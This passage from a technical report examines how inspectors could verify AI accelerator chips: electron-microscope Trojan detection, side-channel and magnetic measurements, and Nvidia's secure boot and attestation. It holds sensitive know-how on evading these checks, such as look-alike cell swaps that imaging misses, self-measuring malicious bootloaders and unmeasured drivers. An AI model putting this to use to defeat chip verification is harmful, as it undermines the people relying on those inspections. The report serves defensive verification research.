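They also built a new detector that flags a cell if the map for some other type fits it clearly better than the map for the type named in the layout file. On the original test, it found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. The 2023 images therefore contained enough information to catch every planted change, which suggests that the earlier software caused the three misses. However, the original team had searched blind, while pictures of the planted changes had been published by the time of the re-analysis.

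The newer detector found every change but did not always produce fewer false positives. Among the replaced cells, false positives fell from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40-nanometre chip. On the 65-nanometre chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the detector misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. The earlier software compares the whole appearance of a cell and is less affected by such spots, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

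The work needed only an ordinary laptop. Finding the vias on the 28-nanometre chip took about 20 hours, and searching for Trojans took about an hour. An analyst also spent two to four hours checking the maps.

The new detector scored perfectly on the original test because none of the planted changes swapped two cells that look the same. Dorschel and colleagues then ran a harder test, checking whether the detector would notice if one cell replaced the other in each of the ten most similar pairs on each chip. On the 28-nanometre chip, it missed a large share of the swaps for the five identical pairs but was much more reliable for the other five. On the 90-nanometre chip, only the most similar pair was practically impossible to tell apart. The researchers also showed, in design files alone, that such swaps could disable a small processor's access controls.

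The researchers suggest that designers avoid any type of cell that looks like another type. At 28 nanometres, this means leaving out nine types. An attacker could still put one of those cells into the chip, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. When the researchers left the nine types out of a design of their own, the chip's area grew by 0.013%, its power use grew by 0.022%, and its timing worsened by 0.047%. They also want the makers of cell libraries to ensure that no two types share a via pattern.

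This costs almost nothing on a new chip but cannot help with accelerators already in use. For those, the inspector could at least use a similarity analysis to identify which cells need another kind of check.

Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their results apply to one kind of image and to four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres. They considered only an attacker who swaps one cell for another from the same library, not one who changes the wiring or the manufacturing process. They also did not test whether electrical measurements would catch the swaps their images could not show.

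### Changes to the doping

Changing the doping, the impurities in the silicon, leaves the visible layout intact. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that an attacker could sabotage a circuit by changing the doping of a few transistors, without changing the wiring.

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) describes an alteration demonstrated on the design of a random number generator. The altered version still passed its built-in self-test and standard tests of randomness, but its security fell from 128 bits to 32. An attacker would then have to try only about four billion possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. A weakness like this would be serious in a chip that generates its own device key, because someone might be able to guess the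 key.

A year later, Sugawara and colleagues replied with *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, which Dorschel and colleagues cite as evidence that electron microscopy can reveal differences in doping. The changes are therefore detectable in principle, but at a higher cost. Dubrova and colleagues say the inspector would have to examine the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the first layer of wiring, as well as all the metal layers. They cite an estimate that a high-quality image of the contact layer costs 16 times as much as one of a metal layer.

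That estimate is more than ten years old and may not hold for a modern accelerator. Dorschel and colleagues still expect uniform images of the doping across an entire die to be expensive and difficult to get, and they treat this imaging as an extra step for cases that justify the cost. Imaging a small area, such as the circuit that generates a device key, would be more practical.

### Scanning less of the chip, or scanning it faster

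Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to image less than a square millimetre of a chip at 28 nanometres. At that speed, imaging a single layer of one Rubin compute die, about 800 square millimetres, would take roughly 3.4 years. It would probably take longer, because finer circuits need finer images, and halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels.

Al Hasan and colleagues aimed to scan a 22-nanometre chip measuring 4 by 4 millimetres in less than a day, which they said would be about ten times faster than existing technology. They planned to scan the whole chip quickly at low resolution, then return only to the areas of interest. At that speed, scanning one layer of a Rubin compute die would take about 50 days.

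The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues addresses the worry that an inspector would discover a Trojan too late to act on it. The simplest solution is to scan only the parts that matter, such as a known security module. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, scanning a module of one square millimetre would take about a day and a half per layer. The inspector could also use more careful methods on such a small area, including imaging the doping.

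This works only if the chip has a separate security module, which Nvidia's GPUs lack. The inspector would also have to trace the module's wiring into the rest of the chip to rule out a decoy. Petrie's off-switch would be even harder to check this way because it has thousands of scattered blocks.

Baker and colleagues also suggest dividing the work among more chips and more equipment. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. An inspector could take 100 copies of a chip, strip each one down to a different layer and image them all at once, rather than removing the layers one after another from a single chip. Several teams could also scan the same layer on different chips, which would help remove noise. Within one layer, a microscope could use many electron beams at once, or technicians could cut the chip into slices and share them out.

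The working paper mentions machines with 260,000 beams each as a sign of what might be possible, but those machines write the masks that foundries use to print circuits and do not inspect finished chips.

Baker and colleagues concede that all this would be expensive, because it requires more and better equipment and the destruction of more chips. At $30,000 each, 100 H100s would cost $3 million, not including equipment. Spreading the layers over many chips also works only if the chips are identical. It is suited to finding a change that a foundry made to a whole production run, but could easily miss an alteration to a single chip. In their working paper, Baker and colleagues present these ideas as possibilities and report no trial of them.

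### Accelerators at 5 nanometres and below

Leading accelerators use manufacturing technologies that foundries label 5 nanometres or smaller. There is no known public trial like that of Puschner and colleagues on such a chip. Karadağ and colleagues found that published work on reverse engineering chips mostly covers technologies from 180 down to 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four publications covered FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that came into use at 22 nanometres around 2012, and none covered the gate-all-around transistors that followed about ten years later.

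These counts are somewhat uncertain. Another 39 publications did not specify which technology they had studied, and the review excluded papers mainly about Trojans. Government and commercial laboratories may also be able to do more than they publish, since Karadağ and colleagues say that the high cost of the equipment concentrates practical use in national security and supply-chain work. Engineers have already delayered a 10-nanometre chip and distinguished individual vias in its memory with an SEM. But a verifier must be able to defend its findings to the other side, and an untested or secret method is a weak basis for doing so.

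The detection of added logic is the result most likely to carry over to AI accelerators. Puschner and colleagues found every added cell on all four chips, even though each was one among hundreds of thousands. A hidden circuit of 40,000 transistors would contain many cells, so an inspector could miss one or two and still detect it. The inspector would need images sharp enough to tell logic from filler, however, and nobody has shown publicly how reliably this can be done across an accelerator die.

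Replaced cells are a harder case. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike as chips shrink further, but their evidence for a trend is weak. Average similarity hardly changed between 90 and 40 nanometres, then rose at 28, where they had only one library, which might be unusual. They believe the detector should still work on more advanced chips as long as vias remain clearly visible and differ between cell types.

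An accelerator would produce far more false positives because it has far more cells. The 2023 test wrongly flagged about one cell in 4,100 on the 28-nanometre chip. A Rubin compute die has around 168 billion transistors. Even if it had only one cell for every hundred transistors, the same error rate would produce about 400,000 false positives. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 1,000 hours. The newer detector's error rate for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip would still produce about 100,000 false positives.

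## What do power, timing and electromagnetic measurements reveal?

Inspectors can measure a chip while it runs and usually return it in working order, so they could test far more accelerators than they could afford to take apart. They would measure side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as power draw, timing and electromagnetic emissions. These depend on both the chip's circuits and the program it is running, so an inspector could use them to look for added circuits or to recognise which code is running.

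### Why a working chip leaks information

A digital chip represents ones and zeros as voltages on its wires. To change a wire from zero to one, the chip has to fill it with electric charge from the power supply. Transistors also let a small current through when they are not switching, which engineers call leakage. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, gives a chip's power draw as:

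P = (½CV² + QV) × f × N + IV

Here V is the supply voltage, C is the capacitance (how much charge the switching circuits hold per volt), and Q is the charge that gates waste as they switch. The clock frequency is f, the amount of switching is N, and the leakage current is I. The first part of the formula grows with clock speed and switching. The last part, IV, depends on how many gates the chip has, including idle ones.

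An added circuit therefore increases leakage whenever the chip is on, and draws more power when it switches. It can also delay signals, either because they have to pass through an extra gate or because a wire that feeds an extra gate takes longer to charge. Every current also creates a magnetic field, and a changing current gives off electromagnetic waves.

A power measurement at the supply gives only a total for the whole chip. An electromagnetic probe can distinguish spots about 60 micrometres apart but measures one point at a time, according to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022).

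### Fingerprinting a family of chips

According to *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, 2010), Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues were the first to look for hardware Trojans in a chip's power draw. They published the work in 2007 as *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (an IC, or integrated circuit, is a chip).

The inspector starts with a few chips, feeds them the same random inputs and records their power draw, repeating each measurement and averaging the results to remove instrument noise. The inspector then takes some of the chips apart to confirm that they contain no Trojans, which makes their recordings a golden reference. Finally, the inspector feeds the same inputs to every other chip and flags any whose power draw falls outside the range of the clean chips.

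Clean chips also differ from one another. Averaging repeated measurements can't remove this process variation because it is a lasting property of each chip. If the total power draw of clean chips differs by 5%, a Trojan that adds 0.1% will not stand out. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used statistics to find combinations of measurements in which altered chips differ from clean ones, even if their totals are similar.

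The tests used simulated encryption circuits with random process variation of ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%, and Trojans that took up between 0.01% and 10% of the chip. UNM reports that the method could detect Trojans as small as 0.1% to 0.01% of the chip's size. However, Jin and Makris (2008), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, say it works when the Trojan is relatively large and process variation is relatively low, and that small Trojans might escape it at 7.5% variation.

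The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 0.01% of it would be 8 million transistors, or 200 times the size of one of Petrie's proposed security blocks. This figure illustrates the scale of an accelerator but is not a measured detection limit, since the experiments used much smaller circuits. Detection will probably get harder, because UNM notes that process variation increases as transistors shrink and that each component contributes a smaller share of the total as chips grow.

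### Circuits that are mostly idle

A typical Trojan has a trigger, which detects a particular signal, and a payload, which does the damage. Ordinary tests are unlikely to set off the trigger, so the payload may stay idle throughout an inspection. The trigger usually has to keep monitoring for its signal, so it may still draw some power, but the trigger circuit can be very small. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, showed that a dormant Trojan can remain hidden from advanced side-channel fingerprinting.

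Measuring leakage is one way to look for idle circuits. UNM describes a 2010 experiment on 45 real 65-nanometre chips. Each chip contained a grid of 4,000 small test circuits, and the researchers could make one of them draw extra current as a Trojan would. They tested nine locations on every chip at ten current levels between 8 and 62 microamps, for a total of 4,050 simulated Trojans.

The researchers measured the steady current at four power connections. On clean chips, the currents at any two connections rose and fell together, so a chip that broke the pattern was suspicious. The researchers also built in calibration circuits to correct for differences in the power wiring, which helped them detect more of the Trojans.

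The experiment is valuable because it used real chips, with their process variation. But the test grid was less than a millimetre across, and the calibration circuits were part of the chip's design, so an inspector cannot add them to an existing accelerator. An accelerator would also leak much more current in total, so the same 8 microamps would be a far smaller share of it.

### Comparing one part of a chip with another

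A Trojan accounts for a larger share of each measurement when the measurement covers a smaller region of the chip. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe methods that measure current separately at several power connections on the die. One method adds up the current over many inputs until the excess over the golden chips is large enough to detect, so a small Trojan takes more inputs to detect than a large one. On a finished accelerator, the package may join these power connections before an inspector can reach them.

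Du, Narasimhan and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Referencing*, used one region of a chip as a reference for another. They chose inputs that made one region work hard while the others did little, measured the current, and then moved on to the next region. For each pair of regions, they calculated the relative difference in current:

S = (I₁ − I₂) / I₁

Suppose one region draws 10 milliamps and another draws 8, so S is (10 − 8)/10, or 0.2. On a chip where process variation raises both currents by 20%, they become 12 and 9.6, and S is still 0.2. If a Trojan adds 0.4 milliamps to the second region of the original chip, S falls to 0.16. The comparison cancels variation that affects the whole chip but keeps the effect of the Trojan. Random differences between individual transistors also tend to average out when enough of them switch together. Differences between one side of the chip and the other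 are harder to remove.

In simulations at 70 nanometres, the researchers hid Trojans that took up less than 0.01% of two circuits, an arithmetic unit and a digital filter. They allowed the voltage at which transistors switch on to vary by up to 20%. The method found 94.1% of the altered arithmetic units and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the clean ones. For the filters, the rates were 93.4% and 2.3% respectively. At those rates, 100,000 clean chips would produce between 900 and 2,300 false alarms.

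Du and colleagues also tested ten real FPGAs (rewirable chips). They loaded a small processor onto each and added a Trojan covering 0.08% of the area to two of them. The method identified both and located the Trojan in the right part of the processor. However, the researchers had set the threshold using all eight clean chips, including the two they then used as clean test cases, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often the method would flag a new clean chip.

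Du and colleagues expect the approach to extend to chips with many cores, which would include GPUs. It would still need a threshold set using trusted chips or detailed simulations, and someone who knows the design well enough to activate one region at a time.

### Timing signals through the chip

A small Trojan can go unnoticed in measurements of a chip's total power. A single signal path contains far fewer gates than the whole chip, so Jin and Makris measured how long signals took to travel through a chip. They simulated a 130-nanometre encryption circuit equivalent to 3,147 simple logic gates and let the delays vary by up to 7.5%.

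Applying 163 test inputs and recording the delay at each of 64 outputs gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, the delays were reduced to three numbers, so each chip could be plotted as a point in three dimensions. The points for 990 clean chips defined a region for each output, and a chip was considered suspicious if its point fell well outside at least one of the 64 regions.

Three of the four Trojans were comparators, each equivalent to four gates, or 0.13% of the design. They sat in the path of a signal, and the method found all of them in 200 simulated chips each. The fourth, a counter about six times larger, only monitored a signal, and Jin and Makris say the method needs further development for Trojans of that type. A Trojan's effect on timing therefore depends on where it connects as well as how large it is.

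An accelerator has far more paths than this small circuit. Jin and Makris believe their method could work on larger chips but say it would need new ways to analyse the data. The method also requires precise measurement of path delays inside the chip. UNM describes later designs with circuits that measure these delays, one with a resolution of about 25 trillionths of a second.

Timing and power measurements also seem poorly suited to detecting the look-alike cell swaps that are hard to see with electron microscopes. Such a swap adds nothing that would draw much extra current. Dorschel and colleagues assume that their swaps would be very hard to detect through power or electromagnetic measurements, and suggest combining them with imaging in future work.

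### Working without a golden chip

If no trusted chip is available, an inspector can still compare the chips with one another. Software uses a large set of measurements to sort the chips into groups, without knowing which ones are clean. The inspector then takes apart one chip from each group and compares it with the layout file. If that chip contains a Trojan, the others in its group probably do too.

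Sorting chips uses up far fewer of them than taking every one apart, and it can catch a foundry that altered only part of a batch. Krachenfels and colleagues point out that the set has to contain at least one clean chip, so sorting alone would not help if every chip carried the same Trojan. Taking a chip apart can reveal such a Trojan, but it brings back the cost and false positives of electron microscopy.

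A simulation of the design can also serve as the golden reference. UNM describes a 2016 method that averages the delay of each path over many real chips and compares the result with a single simulation. Averaging cancels random variation but not the effect of a Trojan present in all the chips. The method is therefore suited to detecting a change to a whole production run, since a change to one chip would mostly disappear in the average.

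### Magnetic images of a running chip

A quantum diamond microscope measures magnetic fields across a wide area at once. Its sensor is a small diamond with many defects, each a nitrogen atom next to a gap in the crystal. The defects glow red under green laser light. Microwaves at certain frequencies dim the glow, and those frequencies shift with the magnetic field. The operator varies the microwave frequency while a camera records the glow, so each pixel gives the field at one spot.

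Ashok and colleagues were the first to use this instrument to look for hardware Trojans. They removed part of the package of a Xilinx Artix-7 FPGA and placed the diamond directly on the silicon. Each image covered a square 3.7 millimetres wide, with pixels of about 6 micrometres, and took one to five minutes. The images mainly showed current in the wires that distribute power. A Trojan changes the pattern by drawing current through those wires.

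The researchers loaded clean and altered designs onto the FPGA and took 80 images of each. A neural network reduced each image to four numbers without using labels that identified the design, and software then sorted the images into groups.

For standard test Trojans in an encryption circuit, the software sorted 87% of images correctly. It mistook 3% of the clean images for altered ones and 2% of the altered images for clean ones. It could not assign 10% of all images to any group. The researchers also built simpler Trojans in a range of sizes. The software sorted 87% of images correctly for the larger ones but only 77% across all sizes, and it missed 37% of the images that contained a Trojan.

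The smallest trigger the researchers detected in the encryption circuit was 0.5% of the circuit's logic, or 55 of the FPGA's basic elements. The diamond did not cover the trigger, so the microscope could detect only the wiring and power supply leading to it. The researchers left this Trojan out of their 87% average.

All the images came from a single FPGA, which is a bigger weakness than the error rates. Reloading one chip with different designs avoids process variation, but in a real inspection the clean and altered circuits would be on different chips. Ashok and colleagues say they still need to test the method on several chips.

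They also compared their results with earlier experiments:

| Measurement | Tested on | Golden reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Simulated 130 nm chip | Yes | 98.2% accuracy |
| Power | Kintex-7 FPGA | No | 88.75% accuracy |
| Reflected radio signal | Cyclone V FPGA | No | 100% accuracy |
| Electromagnetic probe | Spartan-6 FPGA | Simulated | All Trojans exceeded the threshold |
| Electromagnetic probe | Virtex-II FPGA | Yes | Trojans visible in the measurements |
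| Magnetic imaging | Artix-7 FPGA | No | 87% accuracy |

The percentages are not a fair ranking of the methods because the experiments used different chips and different versions of the Trojans. For example, the Spartan-6 experiment looked only for active Trojans, while most of those in the magnetic imaging test had an idle payload. Reflected radio signals had a perfect score, but Krachenfels and colleagues say that approach can detect only larger changes, and finds dormant Trojans reliably only if the inspector accepts many false positives.

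Magnetic imaging of one Rubin compute die would be fairly quick, needing about 60 images, or one to five hours for a single pass. But the FPGA's power wiring lay directly under the diamond, whereas an accelerator's die usually lies face down, so the silicon would separate the diamond from the wiring and the extra distance would blur the image. The diamond would also have to sit where the cooler normally goes while the chip is running.

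### Impedance

Impedance is how strongly a circuit opposes alternating current, and it changes with frequency. Everything connected to a chip's power supply affects the supply's impedance, including circuits that never switch, so measuring it could reveal a dormant Trojan. The board has the most influence at low frequencies, while the chip and its package wiring matter more at high frequencies.

*PDNPulse* (2022) reports tests on small circuit boards. Adding a 1-ohm resistor raised the impedance at low frequencies from 0.2 to 1.2 ohms. Normal manufacturing differences between boards are about 10%, so the method should detect added resistors larger than 0.02 ohms. Adding a microcontroller changed the impedance at frequencies above 100 megahertz. The tests covered only parts added to a board, not changes inside a chip.

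Sensors inside a chip can also monitor its surroundings. *ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2022) reports detecting an electromagnetic probe close to the package, and slight polishing of the package. *BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik, 2024) used a 16-nanometre AMD chip to detect the tampering needed to expose the back of the silicon, and repeated the tests at different temperatures. Such a sensor would presumably also react to an inspector who removed a lid to take infrared images.

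*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) extended the idea to packages with several dies, which makes it more relevant to accelerators. The test device was a high-end FPGA whose dies sit on a shared interposer. One trusted die contains 32 blocks, each with a circuit that draws current at a chosen frequency and a sensor that measures small changes in voltage. The dies share a power network, so the sensor readings also depend on the neighbouring dies and the interposer. The verifier compares these readings with a golden recording.

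The verifier also picks a random combination of blocks and frequencies for each check, so nobody can pass by replaying an old answer. Monfared and colleagues showed that the system could detect tampering with the interposer and a hardware Trojan in a neighbouring die.

An FPGA's owner can load these sensors as part of its configuration. An accelerator's designer would have to build them into the chip, and the verifier would have to trust the die that contains them, which it has little reason to do if it distrusts the designer. Outside instruments avoid that problem but reveal less about the inside of the package.

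### Recognising which code is running

A program affects a chip's power draw because different instructions use different circuits. Du and colleagues tested this on an FPGA by choosing inputs that activated the adder, subtractor, multiplier or shifter and measuring the current for each. A verifier might use the same effect to check firmware by recording a chip's power draw as it starts up with an approved version, then comparing later startups with that recording. Unlike attestation, in which the chip reports on itself, this evidence would come from the verifier's own instruments.

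Some related experiments suggest that chip activity leaves a recognisable pattern. Ashok and colleagues cite earlier work in which a diamond microscope detected small groups of ring oscillators, simple circuits that switch constantly, on an FPGA. It could also distinguish patterns of activity through an unopened package, with only slightly lower accuracy than through an opened one. But firmware runs a changing sequence of instructions, which an instrument that averages over a minute or more would blur together. Newer diamond microscopes can record thousands of images per second, although Ashok and colleagues had not yet used this capability on chips.

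Monfared and colleagues describe earlier sensors on one die that could detect unusual behaviour in software running on neighbouring dies. The readings were noisy and imprecise, and classifying them with acceptable accuracy required advanced machine learning.

None of these experiments identified a firmware version or used a GPU. On an accelerator, the verifier would have to separate the firmware's activity from everything else the chip was doing. The verifier would also have to allow for manufacturing differences between chips, which would make recordings of the same firmware vary slightly. Changing only a few instructions could disable a compliance feature but have little effect on total power draw. Even a reliable match would show only which firmware was running during the measurement.

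As with laser imaging, the prover might object that the recordings could reveal the device key. Krachenfels and colleagues note that researchers have used side channels to recover the keys that protect FPGA configurations.

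## Can an inspector establish which firmware a chip is running?

A location check or usage meter that runs as firmware stops working if the chip's owner loads different firmware. An inspector can request an attestation from the accelerator, a signed report of what it has loaded. But the chip's own firmware helps produce that report, so the inspector may also want evidence that does not depend on the chip.

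### Secure boot, from the boot ROM to the driver

Secure boot and attestation both use hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called the file's hash. Changing the file even slightly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A signer makes a digital signature with a private key that only they should hold, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

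A chip checks its firmware in stages, because it needs some firmware to do the checking. It starts with the boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The boot ROM loads the next piece of firmware, checks the designer's signature on it and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on.

Nvidia does not publish a full description of this process for its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together for the H100 from patents, a forum post by an Nvidia engineer, and messages they intercepted between the GPU and its software. The H100 contains several small processors that manage its security, and they start in sequence:

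1. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its boot ROM checks its firmware, and some systems have a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that checks the same firmware.
2. The driver, which is the software on the server's main processor that controls the GPU, places two more pieces of firmware in the server's ordinary memory. It tells the Foundation Security Processor where to find the first.
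3. The Foundation Security Processor copies that piece into the GPU, checks its signature and lets it run.
4. The new piece copies the second into the GPU's memory and checks it too.
5. The second piece starts running on the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU.

The driver delivers much of the firmware, but the GPU doesn't check the driver itself. Secure boot blocks firmware without a valid signature, but an inspector can't use it to determine which signed version is running or whether the owner has turned secure boot off.

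### Measured boot

In measured boot, the chip records a hash of each component before running it. Many systems combine these hashes into a single record, which they update with this rule:

new record = H(old record ‖ H(next component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. The hardware lets firmware add to the record but not overwrite it, so a malicious component can't remove its own hash once an earlier component has recorded it.

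In a toy version, three components have the fingerprints 12, 47 and 85, and the record starts at 0. In place of a real hash function, each update multiplies the old record by 31, adds the next fingerprint and keeps the last three digits. Now suppose someone alters the second component, which changes its fingerprint from 47 to 48.

| Record | Approved firmware | Second component altered |
|---|---|---|
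| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first component | 12 | 12 |
| After the second component | 419 | 420 |
| After the third component | 074 | 105 |

The third component is the same in both cases, but the final record differs because it depends on everything loaded before. It also depends on the order, so loading the third component before the second would give 214. With this toy rule, an attacker could easily find another component that also produces 74, but a real hash function makes that impractical.

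### How Nvidia's attestation works

Nvidia's report contains 64 separate records instead of one combined value, so a mismatch also shows which part differs. Nvidia says the records cover the hardware configuration, the firmware in the board's flash memory, the GPU's state during start-up and while running, and code that the driver loads onto the GPU.

The verifier first sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the GPU includes in its report. Without the nonce, the owner could record a report while approved firmware was loaded and present it after changing the firmware.

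The GPU then signs the report with a separate attestation key. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU creates this key by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, and uses its device key to sign a certificate for it. Changing the firmware therefore changes the attestation key.

To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The driver supplies some of these certificates, and a compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. It also uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any certificates in the chain.

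Finally, the verifier reads the firmware and driver versions from the report and downloads the reference measurements for those versions. Nvidia creates these when it builds the software, then signs and hosts them. If any measurement in the report doesn't match its reference, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Nvidia's current *GPU Claims* page lists more than 30 results that its tools can return, including whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot was on and whether the GPU's debugging functions were enabled. The page's check of the GPU's type refers only to the Ampere and Hopper generations, but Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide*, updated in October 2025, also has examples for Blackwell. On the Blackwell system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier checks a report from the server's Intel processor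 together with the GPU's report. The GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after these checks succeed.

A verifier can run the comparison on its own computer, but it still depends on Nvidia for the certificates and reference measurements. Even Intel's verification service passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service. According to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, anyone can download the reference measurements. A verifier can therefore keep copies and notice if Nvidia changes them. But the measurements are hashes, so an outsider can't tell from them what the firmware does.

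Nvidia says its service for reference measurements collects IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies each GPU. A government that used the service in an arms-control inspection might not want a company in the other country to have that information.

### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report proves only that someone who controlled the chip's key answered the verifier's challenge with approved measurements. This is narrower than Nvidia's claim that attestation proves that "GPU hardware is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware".

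The attestation report does not show that the approved firmware has no flaws. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in how an H100 running Nvidia's firmware protects its communications with the server, and reported them to Nvidia. A vendor may fix such flaws in a later release, but a GPU running an older release can still match the reference measurements for that older release. The verifier therefore has to decide which versions to accept, unless Nvidia has already revoked the old ones.

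The attestation report also leaves out the driver that runs on the server. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user described loading a modified driver and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. According to the reply, the measurements cover the flash firmware, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. The server's main processor has to provide separate evidence about the driver. If a compliance feature relies on the driver, a clean GPU report is therefore not enough to show that the feature is intact.

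A signature also can't show that the key never left the chip, so a stolen key is as dangerous here as it is for location checks. Even if the key is safe, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a valid report may not show which machine is at the other end of a connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation also doesn't show where the machine is.

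Finally, the report describes one moment. The owner could load different firmware an hour later, and nothing in the old report would change.

### Firmware that reports on itself

Baker and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The firmware helps measure itself, so a malicious version might hide its own changes.

In the toy example, an honest boot process ends with the record 74. Each component records the next one before running it, but no firmware runs before the first component to check it. If the first component is malicious, it can record 12, 47 and 85 regardless of what it loads. The final record would still be 74, and the chip would sign a report containing that number.

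Baker and colleagues compare this to an attack that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, to secretly add a backdoor to other programs. The altered compiler could also make the same alteration to new copies of itself, and anyone who read the source code would find nothing wrong.

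Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need to take chips apart and scan the memory that stores the firmware. To limit the work, they would ideally scan only the first-stage bootloader, the code that starts everything else. If the hardware and early firmware are sound, they think the rest can be attested relatively easily. They also expect attestation to catch less sophisticated changes even without a physical check.

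How much this problem matters depends on whom the verifier distrusts. A chip's owner can't rewrite the boot ROM, so if the verifier trusts Nvidia and its foundry, the ROM is probably genuine. The remaining danger is a flaw in that code, like those researchers have found in Apple's boot ROM. If the verifier distrusts the designer or the foundry, the code could have been malicious from the start, and even a perfect attestation would provide little reassurance.

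### Reading the firmware directly

An accelerator's firmware is stored in several places, some much easier to inspect than others. The flash memory on the board is the most accessible. An inspector can read it with separate equipment and compare its contents with a file from the designer, without relying on the GPU's own report. The GPU usually still works afterward.

Reading the flash memory shows what is stored there, but not what the GPU is running. It also misses the firmware that the driver loads from the server at each start, so the inspector would need copies of those files. According to Gu and colleagues, a small memory chip attached to the GPU can store whether Confidential Computing is on, and a change to this setting takes effect only after the next reset. An inspector who read the setting between a change and the reset could misjudge how the GPU was operating.

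Encryption limits what an inspector can learn from a stored firmware file. If every chip stores the same encrypted file, the inspector can check that it matches an approved copy but can't see what the code does. If each chip encrypts the file with its own key, even that comparison fails, because identical firmware is stored as different data on every chip.

The boot ROM is part of the silicon, so an inspector has to take the chip apart to read it independently. Some types of ROM store each bit as a difference in the wiring that a scanning electron microscope can show. Others store bits in the doping, which is much harder to image. The four-chip trial by Puschner and colleagues provides no error rates for either type.

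A boot ROM covers only a tiny area. A 128-kilobyte ROM with one transistor per bit would fit in a square about 70 micrometres wide at Rubin's average density. At the speed of the 28-nanometre trial, imaging that square would take about 11 minutes per layer. If the pixels had to be one-fifth as wide, it would take almost five hours. Most of the effort would go into preparing the chip and finding the right memory. The H100 has boot ROMs in at least two of its processors, and Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor handles attestation. A talk at an Nvidia conference identified it as the Foundation Security Processor, but Nvidia's patents describe a different one.

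An inspector who recovered the boot ROM's contents would still need something to compare them with, such as a copy of the code from a designer the verifier trusts.

Fuses can record whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is permanently off. The attestation includes measurements of the fuses, but these come from the chip itself. To confirm them physically, an inspector would have to open the package and image the fuses, and some types of fuse are easier to read this way than others. The device key is also stored in fuses, so the prover might object unless the inspector examined only the fuses that hold settings.

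The code running inside the GPU is the hardest part to check. Gu and colleagues could not monitor it directly because it runs within the GPU and most of it is closed-source. They tried reading all 16 megabytes of the address range through which a server accesses an H100's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings and status. In normal mode, about 8% of roughly four million reads returned a nonzero value. With Confidential Computing on, only 1,042 did. Nvidia designed this restriction to stop a cloud operator from spying on a customer, but it also blocks an inspector who connects through the server. The researchers asked Nvidia what the registers that remain visible do.

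Power and electromagnetic recordings, the other possible source of outside evidence, have not yet identified a firmware version on a GPU.

### Independent reviews and open designs

Even reliably identifying firmware would not show that it is safe. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, launched a review programme called SAFE in 2023. According to Microsoft, which helped create the programme with Google, large data-centre operators previously arranged their own audits, and the results of each were typically available only to that operator.

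In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe the review process from the point of view of NCC Group, a security company that carries out the reviews. The reviewer first uses the vendor's internal documents and circuit diagrams to work out which attacks a product might face. The review can then have up to three stages, called scopes. Scope 1 looks for vulnerabilities in a single component, such as mistakes in the source code. Scope 2 examines how components interact. Scope 3 covers physical attacks and may include practical tests on the hardware. In one recent Scope 3 review, NCC Group quickly found that physical attacks on a device's secure boot were plausible. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson do not name the device or say whether it was an accelerator.

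A SAFE review gives the vendor a detailed report, not a pass or fail result. The vendor has a chance to fix the problems and decides whether the reviewer may publish a short version. A vendor must publish that version to claim SAFE endorsement, but it can keep an unfavourable review private by giving up the claim. Each endorsement covers one combination of product and firmware, so a new release needs another review. An endorsement therefore helps a verifier only if the chip's attestation identifies the same release and the review covered the attacks that a chip's owner could make.

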